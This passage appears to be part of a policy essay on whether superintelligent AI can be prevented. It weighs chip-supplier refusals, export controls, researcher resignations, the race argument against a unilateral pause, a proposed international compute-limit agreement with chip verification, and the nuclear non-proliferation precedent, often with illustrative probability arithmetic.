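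Even if the rule works perfectly, it restrains only some developers. Suppose five of the ten developers in the example are Chinese, and the supplier sells only to the other five. The chance that a willing developer gets the input falls only from 0.65 to 0.41, because an American developer can still buy as many chips as it can afford. Donald Trump wants more data centres in the United States and has threatened penalties for companies that build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His government is using the chokepoints to influence who builds advanced AI rather than to stop it being built.

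### Ways round a refusal

A supplier that halts production can't remove the chips already running, which is the most obvious limit on its power. A government can still regulate how their owners use them. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs permission to start renting its American chips to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule works only if the authorities know where the chips are and who the customers are.

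Smugglers have reason to hide their shipments from the authorities. According to a US indictment that dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes, one group used hair dryers to remove the serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers, then stuck the labels on dummies so that inspectors would not notice that the real servers had gone to China. In another case, a contractor pleaded guilty to diverting Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion.

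A refusal also encourages the buyer to find a substitute. Beijing has held back large-scale imports of the H200, although Washington permits them, because it wants to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 of these chips are sitting in Hong Kong, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over*. China is also trying to replace ASML. According to a July press report, a Chinese company had begun to make a machine that uses deep ultraviolet light, the generation before EUV, though analysts doubt that China can quickly produce many. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits might slow China down but will not stop it from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Dassen has an interest in this argument, since ASML would lose sales under tighter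 limits. His forecast still allows for a delay of a few years, and a chokepoint has to last only for the period in question.

Better training methods gradually reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A developer that can get only a small fraction of that number today may therefore have enough within a few years.

Suppliers mostly want to sell. Nvidia spent years lobbying for permission to sell more to China, and made $2.4 billion there from its licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending in October 2026. In November, days after its chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, it announced that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but American politicians were putting it under heavy pressure at the time. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales this year. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that when the US Congress considered a bill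 to make allies restrict more of these sales, the Dutch trade minister replied, "We will not simply be told what to do".

These disputes concern a single country. To prevent superintelligence, a supplier would have to refuse every developer that might build it, including its best customers. None of these companies has shown any sign of doing that voluntarily, so a 0.5 chance of refusal is far too high. If the chance were 0.02, the probability in the example would fall only from 0.65 to 0.64. Chokepoints matter mainly because a government can compel the few companies that control them.

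### When researchers refuse

A developer also depends on its employees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If enough of them refused to do this work, no developer could continue.

A few employees have left in protest. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. That month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on staff who care about safety to leave the frontier companies.

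Companies can probably replace most individual researchers who leave, because the work is well paid and many people want it. A researcher could stop a developer by leaving only if nobody else could do the same job, so a strike would need a large share of the field to join. Resignations by worried researchers also leave fewer people in the company to argue for slowing down. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried about superintelligence and half of those resign, the worried share falls from 30 to 18 per cent, or to 15 per cent if the company fills the vacancies with enthusiasts.

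The other reply is that AI now does much of the research, so people matter less. How much less depends on whether AI can do the work of those who leave. Suppose people and AI each contribute half of a company's research, and half the people leave. The company loses a quarter of its output if their work is interchangeable, but could lose half if every experiment needs human judgement that AI cannot supply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions both that few experts can now push the frontier and that their work is likely to be automated. Staff therefore have the most power to stop a willing developer now, and will have less as their work is automated.

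Mass refusal would be easier to organise if it were conditional, for instance if researchers at every company pledged to stop once 70 per cent of their colleagues had pledged too. Companies could still carry on with the remaining researchers unless there were too few to do the work. Employees may have more influence as witnesses, because a single employee can tell a government what a company is doing.

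### Active prevention and the West Point argument

When a government forces a supplier to refuse a developer, the developer faces active prevention rather than disinclination. Prevention can work even if most people are indifferent to superintelligence or in favour of it, because it needs only a few actors strong enough to stop every willing developer.

Chalmers thought prevention was "entirely possible" but did not find it obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He gave no argument for this doubt, but arithmetic supports it. Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt a year and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. They would have a 60% chance of stopping every attempt for ten years, but only an 8% chance of doing so for fifty. To have an even chance of stopping every attempt for a century, they would need a 99.3% chance of stopping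 each one.

Early successes at prevention might deter later attempts, which would make these figures too pessimistic. If the purpose of prevention is to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, it also needs to last only until they have done so. But Chalmers's argument allows for centuries, so a successful thirty-year ban would count as a delay under his argument.

In a footnote to the same sentence, Chalmers also questions whether a government would even try to prevent AI+. He describes the West Point discussion, in which the cadets and staff expected that preventing AI+ at home would only help a foreign power build it first. The argument also assumes, as Chalmers points out, that a Chinese AI+ would be far riskier than an American one from the American government's standpoint.

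Some illustrative numbers show what else the argument assumes. Let the expected harm to the United States be 1 if an American developer builds AI+ first and 3 if a Chinese one does. If the government lets its companies continue, suppose that they win with probability 0.8. The expected harm is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

If the government stops them and China then builds AI+ with probability f, the expected harm is 3f, so stopping is better whenever f is below about 0.47. The consensus at West Point makes sense if f is close to 1, meaning nobody can stop or dissuade China. It is an argument against preventing AI+ only at home. An agreement that made f small enough would reverse its conclusion, even if nobody's opinion of China changed.

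American leaders still reason much as the cadets did. Bessent says the country's AI companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Amodei says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland accepts the worry about China, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

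### A proposed agreement and how to check it

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted the text of such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

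| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

Training DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

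To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would trace sales records, look for unusual electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This threshold is about a fiftieth of the limit in the American rule on rented chips. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take around two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². A small unmonitored group could therefore break the rule for medium-sized runs fairly easily.

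Better training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary operations about sevenfold, by the same estimates. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods too, and check compliance through interviews with researchers, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Enforcing this ban would probably be harder than counting chips, because ideas use no electricity and researchers can keep them in their heads.

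Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose a technical way for governments that distrust each other to monitor chips. Each AI chip would have a small security processor that could prove what the chip had been doing. Because each side would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design, a device could have two processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would catch a batch of n compromised devices with probability

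1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.10 for 100 devices, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 5,000. Random checks are therefore good at catching fraud on the scale of a frontier training run and poor at catching small thefts. They also do nothing about older chips that lack the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce agreements of this kind, leaves out consumer graphics cards, and assesses only whether each method is technically feasible, not whether governments would accept it.

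Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the will to adopt their agreement. It would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think the danger from superintelligence is worse. The steps that the United States and China have taken together do not limit what AI anyone may train. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails", without giving details. They also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

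### States that refuse to join

An agreement among states might have the same unanimity problem as one among developers. A state that stays outside could shelter a developer, much as Malaysia has hosted chips for Chinese companies that could not import them. Scher and colleagues say a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

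The coalition does not need a state's consent if it can deny that state the means to build superintelligence. This matters because unanimous consent is unlikely. If each of 190 states independently had a 0.99 chance of joining, the probability that all of them would join is 0.15. A country with no advanced chip factories depends on the coalition's members for chips, which they can withhold. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls and sanctions, and disrupt a project by other means if those failed.

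The agreement therefore needs unanimity only among states that the coalition can neither deprive of chips nor coerce. China is one, since it makes its own chips and has nuclear weapons. The United States is another, and a few more might qualify. If there were five such states and each had a 0.99 chance of joining, all five would join with probability of about 0.95. A single refusal would still defeat the agreement, but five governments are few enough to negotiate directly. More states could qualify if they learned to make advanced chips or stockpiled them before the agreement began.

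A state can also join an agreement and then cheat. Scher and colleagues consider covert state projects one of the main threats to their agreement. They expect that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Governments could therefore return to the West Point argument years after everyone had signed. Good inspections would reduce the temptation to abandon the agreement, because each government would have less reason to fear that another was secretly ahead.

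### The nuclear precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. People generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after leaving.

That is a considerable success at limiting the spread of a weapon. Each new nuclear state made the world more dangerous but did not make the treaty pointless. A ban on superintelligence has to meet a far higher standard, because it fails the first time anyone succeeds in building it. If one counts four failures in 56 years and assumes a constant rate, the chance of avoiding a failure is 49% over ten years and 12% over thirty. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty took effect. But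 even at half that rate, the ban would have only about a one in three chance of lasting thirty years.

The nuclear treaty also let five states keep their weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, so the states that stayed outside could complain of unequal treatment. The draft agreement on superintelligence would instead ban it for everyone. That might make the agreement easier to accept, though the United States and China would still have the most say in how it worked. Scher and colleagues also cite the protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before it spreads, but governments probably gave up much less by forgoing those lasers than they would by forgoing superintelligence.

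Nuclear history also offers some evidence that controlling materials works better than controlling knowledge. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of unilateral action. One publication was enough to end the secrecy, but no private group has built a hydrogen bomb since, largely because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

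Chips could play the same role for superintelligence that plutonium plays for nuclear weapons, but they are harder to control. Millions are already in use, and most of their owners want them for ordinary commercial reasons. Physics also sets a rough minimum for the amount of plutonium in a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year.
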